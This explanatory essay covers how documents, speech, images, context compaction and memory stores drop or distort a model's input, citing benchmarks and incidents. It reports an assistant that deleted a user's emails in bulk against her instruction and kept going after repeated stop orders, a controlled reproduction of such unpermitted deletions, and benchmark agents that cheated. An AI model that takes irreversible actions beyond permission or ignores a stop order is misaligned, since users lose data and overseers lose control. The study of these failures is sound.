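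## Errors made when documents, speech and images are converted

Tool results usually reach the harness as text, but software has to convert scans, voice recordings and X-rays before a model can use them. Conversion can lose content, as truncation does, but it can also replace content with something that looks correct.

The best-known case involved no AI. In August 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel reported that Xerox WorkCentre machines were changing numbers in the documents they scanned. On one building plan, a room of 21.11 square metres came out as 14.13, which was the area of another room. The machines used a compression method called JBIG2, which saves space by storing one of several small patches of a page that look alike and reusing it in place of the others. If two different numbers looked similar enough, the software replaced one with the other. The wrong digits were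 copied from elsewhere on the page, so they were sharp, without the blurred or broken characters that usually warn readers of a poor scan. Xerox first attributed the problem to a low-quality setting, but later confirmed that a bug could affect higher settings too, and released a fix.

### How a page becomes text

Some PDFs contain text that a program can copy out, though the file may not store it in reading order. With a scan, the program must first recognise the characters, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). Many document parsers work in stages, dividing the page into regions, recognising the characters in each, rebuilding the tables and putting everything in reading order. Others use a single model to turn the page image directly into text, and they make the same kinds of mistakes.

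*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on PureDocBench, a benchmark of 1,475 pages. The researchers generated the pages from web code, so they knew what each page contained. They also made two damaged versions of every page. One has simulated defects such as uneven lighting, and the other is a photograph of a printout or screen, or a compressed screenshot. The table gives an example of what went wrong at each step.

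| Step | What it does | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Finds columns, sidebars and tables | A model left out a sidebar that listed laboratory apparatus |
| Character recognition | Turns shapes into characters | GLM-OCR changed the total on a shipping document from $426,370 to $420,370 |
| Tables | Matches values to rows and columns | A model attached 20% of a payment to hardware delivery, which should have had 40% |
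| Reading order | Puts the regions in sequence | GLM-5.3-Flash, the best model overall, scored only 60 out of 100 |

An error in reading order can change the meaning even if every character is right. Suppose a clinic's discharge sheet has two columns. The left column reads "Stop taking" and, on the next line, "ibuprofen". The right column reads "Continue taking" and then "metformin". A parser that reads straight across produces "Stop taking Continue taking ibuprofen metformin", which no longer shows which drug to stop.

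Many of the other errors were equally small. One model dropped "Hazelnut" from a photographed menu, which could matter a great deal to a diner with an allergy. Another changed a software timeout from 30,000 milliseconds to 300,000. A third changed the event name "payment.completed" to "payment.completes", and a program waiting for the original name would ignore the altered one. Poor image quality doesn't reliably predict such errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro misread a growth figure of +11% as 112% in the version with simulated uneven lighting, but read it correctly in both the clean version and the real recapture.

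The best model averaged 79.69 out of 100 over the three versions, and the mean across all models was 63.84. Scores were 3.34 points lower on the simulated defects than on the clean pages, and 11.61 points lower on the real recaptures. These scores combine the accuracy of text, formulas and tables, so they don't measure the share of pages with a serious error. The researchers chose the individual examples, so these show that such errors happen but not how often.

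### Why average scores hide serious errors

The usual measure of text recognition is the character error rate:

character error rate = (wrong + missing + extra characters) / characters in the correct text.

Character error rate does not reflect how much harm an error can do. On a page of 3,000 characters, a parser that misreads one digit of a dose has an error rate of 0.03%, and one that drops the word "not" from "not allergic to penicillin" has a rate of about 0.1%. A few dozen misplaced spaces would produce a much higher rate but do almost no harm.

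Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead score errors by severity in *ParseBench-2*. They sorted 330 possible changes to a correct transcript into levels by how much each could affect a reader, and set how far the score has to fall for each level.

| Severity | Example | Required fall, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A reversed negation, a wrong digit, or a digit misread as a letter in an identifier | At least 10 |
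| Major | A missing value whose label is still there | At least 5 |
| Minor | A spelling mistake | 1 to 25 |
| Benign | The same table in a different markup language | None |

To apply these rules, they compute a recovery score, which measures how much of the page the parser got right, and a cap, which falls with each error:

cap = 100 − 10 × critical errors − 5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors.

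Minor errors can lower the cap by at most 15 points, and the cap can't go below zero. The page's final score is the lower of the recovery score and the cap, so a parser can't make up for a wrong dose by getting the rest of the page right.

On long pages, repeated errors count for less. For plain text, the first critical error counts in full, and on pages longer than 400 tokens, each additional one counts as 400 divided by the page's length in tokens. Five wrong numbers on a 300-token page result in a cap of 50. On a 1,200-token page, they count as 1 + 4 × 400/1,200 = 2.33 errors, and the cap is 76.7. This is questionable for medical records, because a doctor who needs the fifth number is no better off if the page is long.

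In one example, a Mistral parser invented a whole table of percentages. Its output scored 98.6 on an older measure, the same as a faithful transcript of the page. With Doulcet and colleagues' method, the parser's output scored 58.7 and the faithful transcript scored 100.

The severity levels are the researchers' own judgement, and they tuned the scoring on the same test cases they use to show it works. They haven't yet tested whether a higher score means fewer wrong answers in applications that use the text. They also work for LlamaIndex, whose parser came first with 90.1 (the best general model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 85.7). They made the test changes deliberately, so the tests don't show how often real parsers reverse a negation. But users can set their own penalties and recompute the scores without rerunning the parsers, so a hospital could decide how heavily to penalise a wrong dose.

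### Accurate text, wrong answers

Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, measured how recognition errors affect a model's answers. They ran ten OCR systems on 570 difficult business documents, then used the recognised text for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from passages found by a search. For each question, software searched the text and gave the ten best-matching passages to GPT-5, which wrote an answer that another model graded.

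They then compared recognition accuracy with answer accuracy for each document type and found four regimes. The figures are averages over the OCR systems.

| Regime | Example | Recognition accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR reliable | Documents in various fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Model compensates | Watermarked pages | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Both weak | Very wide pages, such as project charts | 28.1% | 49.1% |
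| Blind spot | Text whose styling carries meaning | 82.9% | 53.0% |

A watermark damages characters here and there but leaves the sentences in place, so GPT-5 can often work out a damaged word from the words around it. It can't do this on very wide pages, where recognition breaks up the structure itself. In the blind spot, recognition seems to have worked and the answers are still wrong about half the time, so somebody who monitors only recognition accuracy would see no problem. (The border between high and low recognition is thin, since 80.5% falls on one side and 82.9% on the other. The answers differ far more.)

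In one contract, a deadline of 90 days and a daily penalty of $5,000 had been struck out and replaced with 60 days and $2,000. OCR copied every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, so the model received the text "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The model noticed that something was wrong, but nothing in its input pointed to the conversion, and it attributed the problem to "drafting errors" in the contract.

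Sun and colleagues also compared the results from one of the OCR systems with those from a perfect transcript. With the OCR text, the search found the necessary evidence in styled documents 10.56 percentage points less often, but answer accuracy fell by 41.19 points. In most of these failures, the search had probably found the right passage, but the passage had lost its styling. On very long pages, both figures fell by 20 to 22 points, which suggests that the search was failing.

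Systems would probably do better than 53.0% on ordinary questions about styled documents. The researchers wrote the questions for these documents by hand and made them refer to styling, such as underlined text or red notes, whereas GPT-5 generated the questions for most other document types. The contract is a fairer test, since anyone might ask about a deadline. The paper is also inconsistent about the best possible result, giving 100% accuracy with perfect transcripts in one analysis and an average of 89.76% in another.

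One remedy is to give the model images of the pages that the search found instead of their text. When Sun and colleagues did this with GPT-5, accuracy on styled documents rose from 40.32% to 51.58%, but average accuracy over all types fell from 73.54% to 52.92%. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) compared searching page images with searching recognised text in a collection of 4,196 documents of varying quality. The researchers had expected the image-based system to cope better with poor scans, but it struggled with kinds of documents it had not been trained on. The text system used a 90-billion-parameter model for recognition and the image system used a 7-billion-parameter model, so size may explain part of the result. Newer models may also read images better than GPT-5. For now, a sensible compromise is to search the text and also give the model the image when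 styling could matter.

### Words that nobody said

Speech recognition systems can output whole sentences that nobody said. The most studied case is Whisper, an open model from OpenAI. Zolkepli (2026) reports in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that Whisper's large-v3 version gets about 4.6 million downloads a month.

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. Its encoder turns the sound into numbers, and its decoder writes the transcript token by token, based on the sound and the words it has already written. The decoder is in effect a language model that takes sound as its prompt. When the sound contains little information, as in a pause, the decoder writes text that is likely in general, such as "thank you for watching". It has no token for silence, so it has to end the transcript instead, which it does badly.

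Koenecke and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2024. According to Zolkepli, they used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a disorder that impairs speech. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied false authority. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reran the recordings with a modified Whisper, which produced no harmful inventions but got stuck repeating itself on 10 recordings.

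The 1% comes from recordings of people talking, and Whisper does much worse on audio without speech. Zolkepli found that large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet room noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as text, the model produced text for every clip. He ran it without OpenAI's safeguards, such as a threshold that discards text when the model's estimated probability of silence is high. His setup is realistic because vLLM, which companies often use to run models, doesn't offer those safeguards.

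Other measurements of large-v3 vary widely. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports invented text for 86.88% of non-speech clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański and colleagues, 2025). The rate depends on the kind and length of the sounds, and a test on clean speech recordings can miss the problem altogether. Zolkepli searched existing collections for clear failures and found them in 54.70% of clips from unedited YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% of clips from a collection of podcasts and videos that its makers had cut to the spoken parts. A recording of a medical appointment is more like the unedited audio because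 it includes pauses and background noise.

Other speech recognition models share this fault. On noise-only files, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) gives rates of 25.2% for Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR and 29.3% for Funasr-ASR, against 4.5% for the method it proposes. Its researchers chose the files, so the gap may overstate the method's advantage. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), several models were asked what a speaker said in a recording with no intelligible speech. Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly answered that there was white noise, but GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a sentence about university tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced one about a movie. A reader who saw only the transcript would have had no reason to doubt either sentence. This is one recording, however, and those two commercial models are no longer current.

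Training a model to output nothing for non-speech audio can make it drop real speech. One version of Whisper, tuned for Malay with extra non-speech audio, wrote words for only 7 of Zolkepli's 42 quiet clips. But the tuned version transcribed only 41.1% of phrases that Whisper tends to invent when a synthetic voice spoke them, against 69.8% for the original model, and it wrote nothing for 58% of clips that contained repeated speech. A filter that deletes commonly invented phrases also deletes "thank you" when a patient says it. Readers are probably less likely to notice missing speech than invented speech, which may look strange in the transcript.

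Zolkepli reduced both errors by training on sounds that should produce an empty transcript and on recordings in which a voice really says the phrases. His best version wrote words for 1 of the 42 quiet clips and transcribed 82.7% of the phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without voices. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activations while it ran, without changing its weights. This cut the error rate they measured from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

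Length limits also affect speech transcription. *MOSS Transcribe Diarize Technical Report* (2026), which presents a competing model, states that a limit on audio length kept GPT-4o from transcribing long meetings and podcasts in full. Models used to check transcripts can also run into length limits. In *Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings* (2026), two models that had to review entire transcripts often reached their output limit before finishing, so they missed most of what they were looking for.

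### Images that lose detail

Software often changes an image before a model processes it, even if the image contains no text. It may shrink the image, crop it, compress it or reduce its range of brightness. (The image may also fail to arrive at all, and models sometimes describe it anyway.)

Shrinking does the most damage to small details. If software reduces an image from width W to width w, a detail p pixels across is afterwards

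p × w / W

pixels across. Suppose a chest X-ray is 2,500 pixels wide and covers 35 cm, so that each pixel covers 0.14 mm. A nodule 5 mm across then spans about 36 pixels and covers about 1,000 pixels in total.

| Image width | Nodule, pixels across | Nodule, total pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 36 | 1,000 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 170 |
| 224 | 3 | 8 |

When the image is shrunk to a width of 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, the nodule keeps less than 1% of its pixels. The heart and ribs are still easy to recognise, so the model can describe the image fluently and correctly while having almost no information about the nodule.

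Cropping removes the edges of an image. If the same X-ray is 3,000 pixels high, cropping it to a central square discards the top and bottom 250 rows, perhaps including the tops of the lungs. Compression to a format such as JPEG smooths away fine texture.

Changes to the brightness range matter most for CT scans, which typically distinguish about 4,000 levels of density, while an ordinary image has 256 levels of grey. If software compresses the whole range into 256 greys, each grey covers about 16 levels, and two tissues that differ by 10 may become the same grey. Radiologists avoid this by displaying a narrow range at a time. But everything outside that range turns pure black or white, so a range that suits the brain can hide a crack in the skull.

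PureDocBench calculated how wide each of its 1,475 pages would be if it were shrunk until its longer side was 1,024 pixels. Long pages become very narrow, and 492 would be less than 512 pixels wide. The calculation was used only to select pages for inspection, and two people then examined the actual images at full resolution. In 83 of the real recaptures (5.63%), the text was too small or unclear to check, although the other two versions of the same pages were readable. The lost details included emergency contacts and a high-voltage warning.

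Removing those 83 images raised 51 models' scores on the real recaptures by an average of 2.32 points. If every page counts about equally, the models scored roughly 41 points lower on the unreadable images than on the rest (2.32 / 0.0563). The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a buyer comparing parsers wouldn't notice the problem. Sun and colleagues' results fit this pattern. GPT-4o's recognition accuracy was 2.8% on very long pages and 3.3% on very wide ones, against 74.9% on normal documents. They didn't test how much of that gap comes from shrinking the image rather than from the unusual layout.

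## Summaries and memories that drop or change earlier input

An agent that works for hours eventually produces more text than its model can process at once. Some harnesses then drop the oldest messages, but most use compaction and continue from a summary. This can remove an instruction that the agent had received intact and had been following.

### How compaction works

Call the history H. It contains the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of tool calls. Compaction has four steps.

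1. Before calling the model, the harness measures the history. It starts compaction when length(H) ≥ αL, where L is the context window in tokens and α is a fraction such as 0.8 or 0.95.
2. The harness sends H to a summariser, usually the same model that does the work. A fixed prompt requests the progress so far, the next steps and anything else the agent needs to continue.
3. The harness replaces H with the summary, C(H).
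4. The agent carries on from C(H), and new messages accumulate after it. When the history is too long again, the harness summarises it again, including the earlier summary.

According to *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI work broadly this way, although Claude Code first tries steps that need less computation, such as compressing large tool results.

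Summaries can be very short even when the history is long. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had two open models compact histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries averaged between 350 and 860 tokens, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of history. Histories of 10,000 tokens produced summaries of about the same length, so each detail is much less likely to be kept when the history is long.

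After step 3, the model receives only the summary and whatever follows it. The harness usually keeps the full transcript in storage, but making a fresh summary from it for every question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with Claude Fable 5, condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. The agent can still reopen files and rerun tools, but it can't recover a remark the user made only in the conversation unless the harness lets it search the transcript.

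Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. The warning is the same each time, so it doesn't help them work out what is missing.

### Questions a summary can't answer

There are fewer than 2^(b+1) possible summaries of at most b bits. There are far more possible histories, so some different histories must share a summary. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two histories have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂), the model can't tell them apart, just as it couldn't tell the clinic's two truncated records apart.

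Suppose a doctor mentions early in conversation H₁ that the patient is pregnant, while in conversation H₂ the patient is not pregnant. Both summaries read "Patient with high blood pressure, doctor comparing treatments." The doctor then asks whether ramipril is suitable, which it isn't in pregnancy. If the model answers yes with probability p from this summary alone, it is right with probability p in H₂ and at most 1 − p in H₁. Its average accuracy over the two cases can't exceed one half, however good the model is. Truncation discards text by a fixed rule, but a summariser has to predict which details will matter before anyone asks about them.

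In an August 2026 paper, Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a problem from communication theory in which Alice knows the history and sends Bob one message of limited length. Bob then receives a question that Alice didn't know when she wrote the message, and he has to answer it from the message alone. Their first theorem is that, for a given limit on error, the shortest summary that stays within the limit is exactly as long as the shortest message that does. The proof is brief because the summariser does what Alice does and the model that reads the summary does what Bob does. Mathematicians have already worked out the minimum message length for many kinds of question, and the theorem lets those results be applied to summaries.

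An agent might list the N software packages that a project uses, each identified by m bits. If the user may later ask whether any given package is on the list, the agent can always answer correctly from a summary only if the summary preserves the entire list. That takes on the order of N × m bits, about as much as storing the list uncompressed.

Another theorem compares summaries with methods that can only keep or delete original entries. Suppose a history may mention any of eight drugs, each name takes 3 bits, and the question is which drugs it mentioned. A summary can record the answer in 8 bits, one yes or no per drug. A keep-or-delete method needs room for all 24 bits, because if the history mentions all eight drugs and the method deletes one, the result is the same as for some shorter history. For n drugs, where n is a power of two, a summary needs n bits and a keep-or-delete method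 needs n log₂ n bits.

These results are information-theoretic, so they don't show what a language model can achieve. If the theory gives a minimum of 10,000 bits, no summariser can use fewer, but a real one may need more. The theorems cover only a single compaction, and they don't apply if someone reads the summary and then picks a question it can't answer.

Tirmazi and colleagues tested how far a real system is from the minimum, using Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses into a conversation and told the service that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. After compaction, they asked 200 such questions in each of three runs, half about addresses on the list. The model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% wrong, which is no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it got 2% wrong.

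The summaries were about 14,000 bits, roughly one five-hundredth of the original. A Bloom filter of that size, a standard data structure for this task, would get about a third of the questions wrong. In each run, Opus wrote a description of the kinds of address on the list and a note that it couldn't store them all. But its later answers were just yes or no in a fixed format, so a user who saw only those answers wouldn't have seen the note. A long, arbitrary list is close to the worst case for a prose summary, and the test covered one service and one task, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

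### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described how OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, had deleted emails from her inbox against her instructions. In her statement, quoted by Willison (2026), she wrote that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Her screenshot shows that she told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it carried on, and she finally had to run to her computer.

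Yue says that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Her statement doesn't include the summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing from it.

Compaction also explains, at most, why the deletions started. Yue sent her orders to stop after they had started, so the same compaction can't have removed those orders. In the basic agent loop that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, the harness doesn't read a new user message until the model stops calling tools. If OpenClaw worked like that, her orders may not have reached the model during the deletions.

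Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the incident under controlled conditions. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, their harness compacted it with the same summary prompt that OpenClaw uses. The agent then received a scripted message to go on, such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

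The agent deleted emails without permission in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 after it. When the first message after compaction repeated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because deleting is also the obvious next step late in a session. Comparing sessions by whether the summary kept the rule gives better evidence. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it kept the rule (8%). The 100 sessions came from 20 random starting points with five continuation messages each, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent trials would be.

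A summary can also change the task. In one session, the user asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that reads the summary and is then told to wait for approval has two conflicting instructions. This may partly explain why repeating the rule didn't stop all the deletions.

### How often instructions survive

Wang and colleagues call a rule like Yue's a side constraint, meaning a requirement or preference from the user that governs how a system carries out a task and continues to apply to later steps where it is relevant. Removing it leaves the main goal intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable. If the doctor asks the clinic's agent to write referral letters and adds "from now on, show me each letter before you send it", writing the letters is the goal and showing them to the doctor first is a side constraint. The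 constraint applies until the doctor changes or withdraws it, or the work it covers is over.

The researchers built a test suite, CONPACT, to measure how often such rules survive. They wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each into 150 long histories, 50 each of chats, tool use and web research. In the main experiment, the rule appeared once, in the user's first message. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the rule. It agreed with a human annotator on all 50 summaries the annotator checked.

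On average, the summaries retained 17% of the rules. That average covers eight compaction methods whose results vary enormously, as this selection shows.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
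| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, which probably explains why it usually did better. The chats are the least realistic part of the test. Each one consists of about 128 separate conversations joined together, so a summariser could reasonably take a rule from the first to have expired. (GPT-5.4-mini also worked on longer histories than the other models, of about 220,000 tokens.)

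The researchers also collected 126 rules that people had written in real requests for software changes, together with the work that coding agents then did. No method retained more than 28.6% of these rules, so artificial histories don't fully explain the losses.

Users can make a rule somewhat more likely to survive summarisation by stating it later, marking it as important or repeating it. When gpt-oss-120b summarised the tool-use histories with OpenClaw's prompt, it kept 36% of rules from the first message and 80% of those in the last message before compaction. With Anthropic's prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0%. The benefit of repeating a rule levels off after about 30 repetitions.

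A rule can also be in the summary and have no effect, so Wang and colleagues measured behaviour as well. They gave a model a situation in which the rule mattered and two possible responses, only one of which obeyed it. From the share of obedient choices they calculate effective retention:

effective retention = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_best − c_none).

Here c_comp is the share after compaction. The baseline c_none is the share when the model receives the full history without the rule, which is needed because a model sometimes picks the obedient response anyway. The upper bound c_best is the share when the rule comes directly after the summary. A value of 1 means that the rule had as much effect after compaction as it did directly after the summary, and 0 means that it had no effect. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt on tool use, c_comp was 60.7%, c_none was 46.1% and c_best was 98.4%,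 so effective retention was 14.6 / 52.3, or about 0.28.

Compaction accounts for only part of that shortfall, because a model can easily miss a rule 100,000 tokens back even when it is still in the context. With the full history, including the rule in its first message, the model chose the obedient response only 65.1% of the time, which would score 0.36 under the same formula. Two smaller models obeyed more often after compaction than with the full history.

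The loss looks much larger when the model writes its own replies and tool calls instead of choosing between two responses. In a test of this kind on six of the rules, gpt-oss-120b followed the rule in 73.4% of cases with the full history and in 31.8% after compaction, only slightly above the 27.8% measured without any rule. I would give this test more weight than the multiple-choice results because it is closer to what an agent does.

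### Why benchmark scores barely change

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers ran agents on three benchmarks whose tasks take hours: reproducing a research paper, rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read, and training a small language model. They set the harness to compact the history at different lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting and about two at the highest.

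The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, but GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers when compaction came late and 0.38 when it came earliest. Small effects on the newer models remain possible because the researchers used few tasks, ran each only twice per setting, and got results for training a model that were too noisy to interpret.

The same runs also lost instructions. The rebuilding task has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and nearly two from the tenth, although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. A summariser cannot restore a rule that the previous summary left out, so the losses accumulate.

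| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Both results can hold because a benchmark score depends mainly on the finished work. The goal stays fixed, and the agent's code and notes are in files, so it can recover most of what it needs by rereading them after a compaction. Similarly, the kernel-trace agent could still find the culprit in other tables after the harness cut it from the listing. But a rule against using the internet is not in any file, and an agent that forgets it can still build a working program and get full marks unless someone checks separately for violations.

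Real conversations show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues studied 44 sessions between people and a coding agent. They used a model to extract 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction began. The next summary lost 19% of them overall. The loss was 6.2% for requirements on what to build, 35.9% for instructions on how to work, and 36.8% for instructions on what to leave alone. The overall loss was 24.5% when measured by a second judge from a different model family.

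These summaries kept 81% of the instructions, compared with 17% in CONPACT, but the two tests count different things. Most of the 81% describes the product itself, which CONPACT excludes by definition. Salle and colleagues also accepted an instruction if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it. The tests used different models too. A real user's rules usually concern the work in progress, which makes them harder to leave out than a rule inserted into somebody else's conversation. Neither figure is a general rate, but across studies, summaries lose rules about conduct more often than they lose the goal.

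It is less clear how often a lost rule leads to a violation. On the rebuilding task, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began. For the real conversations, the researchers measured only the summaries, not what the agents did next. The best evidence that a lost rule changes behaviour is still the inbox experiment, which used one model and one task.

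### Keeping rules outside the summary

A harness can store rules outside the summary, which may drop them. Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each user message for side constraints as it arrives. The harness adds any constraints the model finds to a list. It appends this list to the summary after every compaction, so the summariser can't remove anything from the list.

The list contained 90.3% of the rules from the chats, 93.7% of those from tool use and 95.1% of those from research. For the open-weight methods, whose summaries had retained between 1% and 12% of the rules on average, the share of choices that obeyed the rule rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. This is within about two points of the model's result when the researchers inserted the rule by hand. The extra work took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. A prompt that told the summariser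 to preserve every lasting constraint helped much less, raising retention in the chats to 37.6% at best.

The gain is large, but the conditions suited the extractor. In the main experiment, each rule began with "For the rest of this session", which made it easy to recognise, and real users are rarely so clear. The extractor reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a project file or a tool result. The process Wang and colleagues describe also adds rules but has no step for removing them. If Yue had later told her agent to delete the emails, the old prohibition would have stayed on the list.

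An agent can still break a rule that is on the list. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even though it had just received the rule again in each one. For irreversible actions such as deleting or sending, it would be safer for the harness to require the user's approval, since compaction doesn't change the harness's code.

### The Claude Code fault

Harnesses also shorten histories by deleting parts of them, and a bug in the deletion code can cause problems for weeks. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to a change made on 26 March.

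Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the harness normally keeps that reasoning in the history so the model has access to its reasons for earlier edits. The service stores the processed history for a while, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the stored copy would be gone and resuming the session would be expensive, so Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to such a session.

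Because of a bug, the harness cleared Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current piece of work disappeared. Claude still had the conversation and could continue working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. The changed history also no longer matched the stored copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

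Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after introducing it. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, for several reasons:

- The fault affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so ordinary tests missed it. The change had passed code reviews by people and by software, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff.
- Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions.
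- An earlier change, in force from 4 March to 7 April, had lowered the default amount of reasoning. The two problems affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline.

At first, the complaints were also hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. No error occurred, and models sometimes repeat themselves or make odd choices even with a complete history. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

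Anthropic doesn't give a figure for how much worse the work became. In a related test, Salle and colleagues removed older reasoning before each summary. GPT-5.4's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6, one of the two models affected by the Claude Code bug, did about as well as before. But they kept the reasoning from the last ten turns, whereas the bug left only one block, so the Opus result may understate the bug's effect.

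An agent can also leave a finding out of its answer even though the finding is still in its history. *COCOABENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, describes an agent that had to use a company's sales data to find the month with the highest profit margin and the year with the most volatile margins. It calculated the figures for both but submitted only the month. Restoring lost input wouldn't fix this error, because the omission is in the output.

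### Memories that outlast a conversation

Compaction affects a single session. Some systems also store memories outside the conversation and bring them back when they seem relevant, sometimes weeks later. Chai and colleagues list MemGPT and Mem0 among the systems that do this. Typically, a model first extracts short notes from the conversation. The software then compares the new notes with the old ones and adds, merges or replaces entries. When a new message arrives, a search selects the notes that match it best, and the harness inserts them into the prompt.

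Each stage can fail differently. Suppose on Monday the doctor tells the clinic's assistant that she is pausing a patient's metformin until a kidney test comes back. On Thursday she writes that the test was fine and the patient can restart it. On Friday she asks for a list of current medicines.

| Stage | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Stores "Patient does not take metformin" on Monday | A temporary pause now looks permanent |
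| Updating | Adds Thursday's restart as a new note and keeps the old one | The store contradicts itself |
| Retrieval | Finds Monday's note on Friday but not Thursday's | The assistant leaves metformin off the list |

Monday's note omitted the reason for the pause and the condition for ending it. On Thursday it also went out of date. A perfect extractor would have prevented the omissions, but even an accurate note becomes outdated if nothing removes or corrects it. On Friday, the model receives a short, plausible statement about the patient that shows no sign of either error.

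Wang and colleagues' list of rules is a simple memory store, and their results suggest how reliable extraction can be. Extraction captured 93% of the rules on average, but only 88.2% of those about actions, such as not sending an email without approval. Losing those rules can do the most immediate harm. If updating and retrieval also worked 93% of the time, and failures at the three stages were independent, a memory would come through all three intact about 80% of the time (0.93³). This figure is only illustrative, because their list has no search and almost no updating.

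KVMEM, a system by Chai and colleagues, stores the whole history instead of rewriting it. When a model reads text, it computes a large set of numbers that it uses to process whatever comes next. KVMEM saves these numbers and reloads the parts that seem relevant to the current step, so nothing has to be discarded in advance. On a set of long programming tasks, the success rate rose modestly, from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4%. KVMEM can still miss a passage that matters when it selects what to reload, but the passage remains in storage and a later step can find it.

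A text-based store can get some of the same protection by keeping the user's words next to each note. Wang and colleagues' extractor saves a short quotation with every rule. In the clinic's case, a quotation from Monday's message would have shown the doctor that the pause was meant to end with the kidney test.

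## Hardware and serving faults that alter the input inside the machine

A prompt can reach the model's server intact and still be altered there if a faulty chip or a software bug changes the numbers the model computes from it. A log of the prompt would still show the correct text, so comparing the log with the source wouldn't reveal the fault.

### The key-value cache

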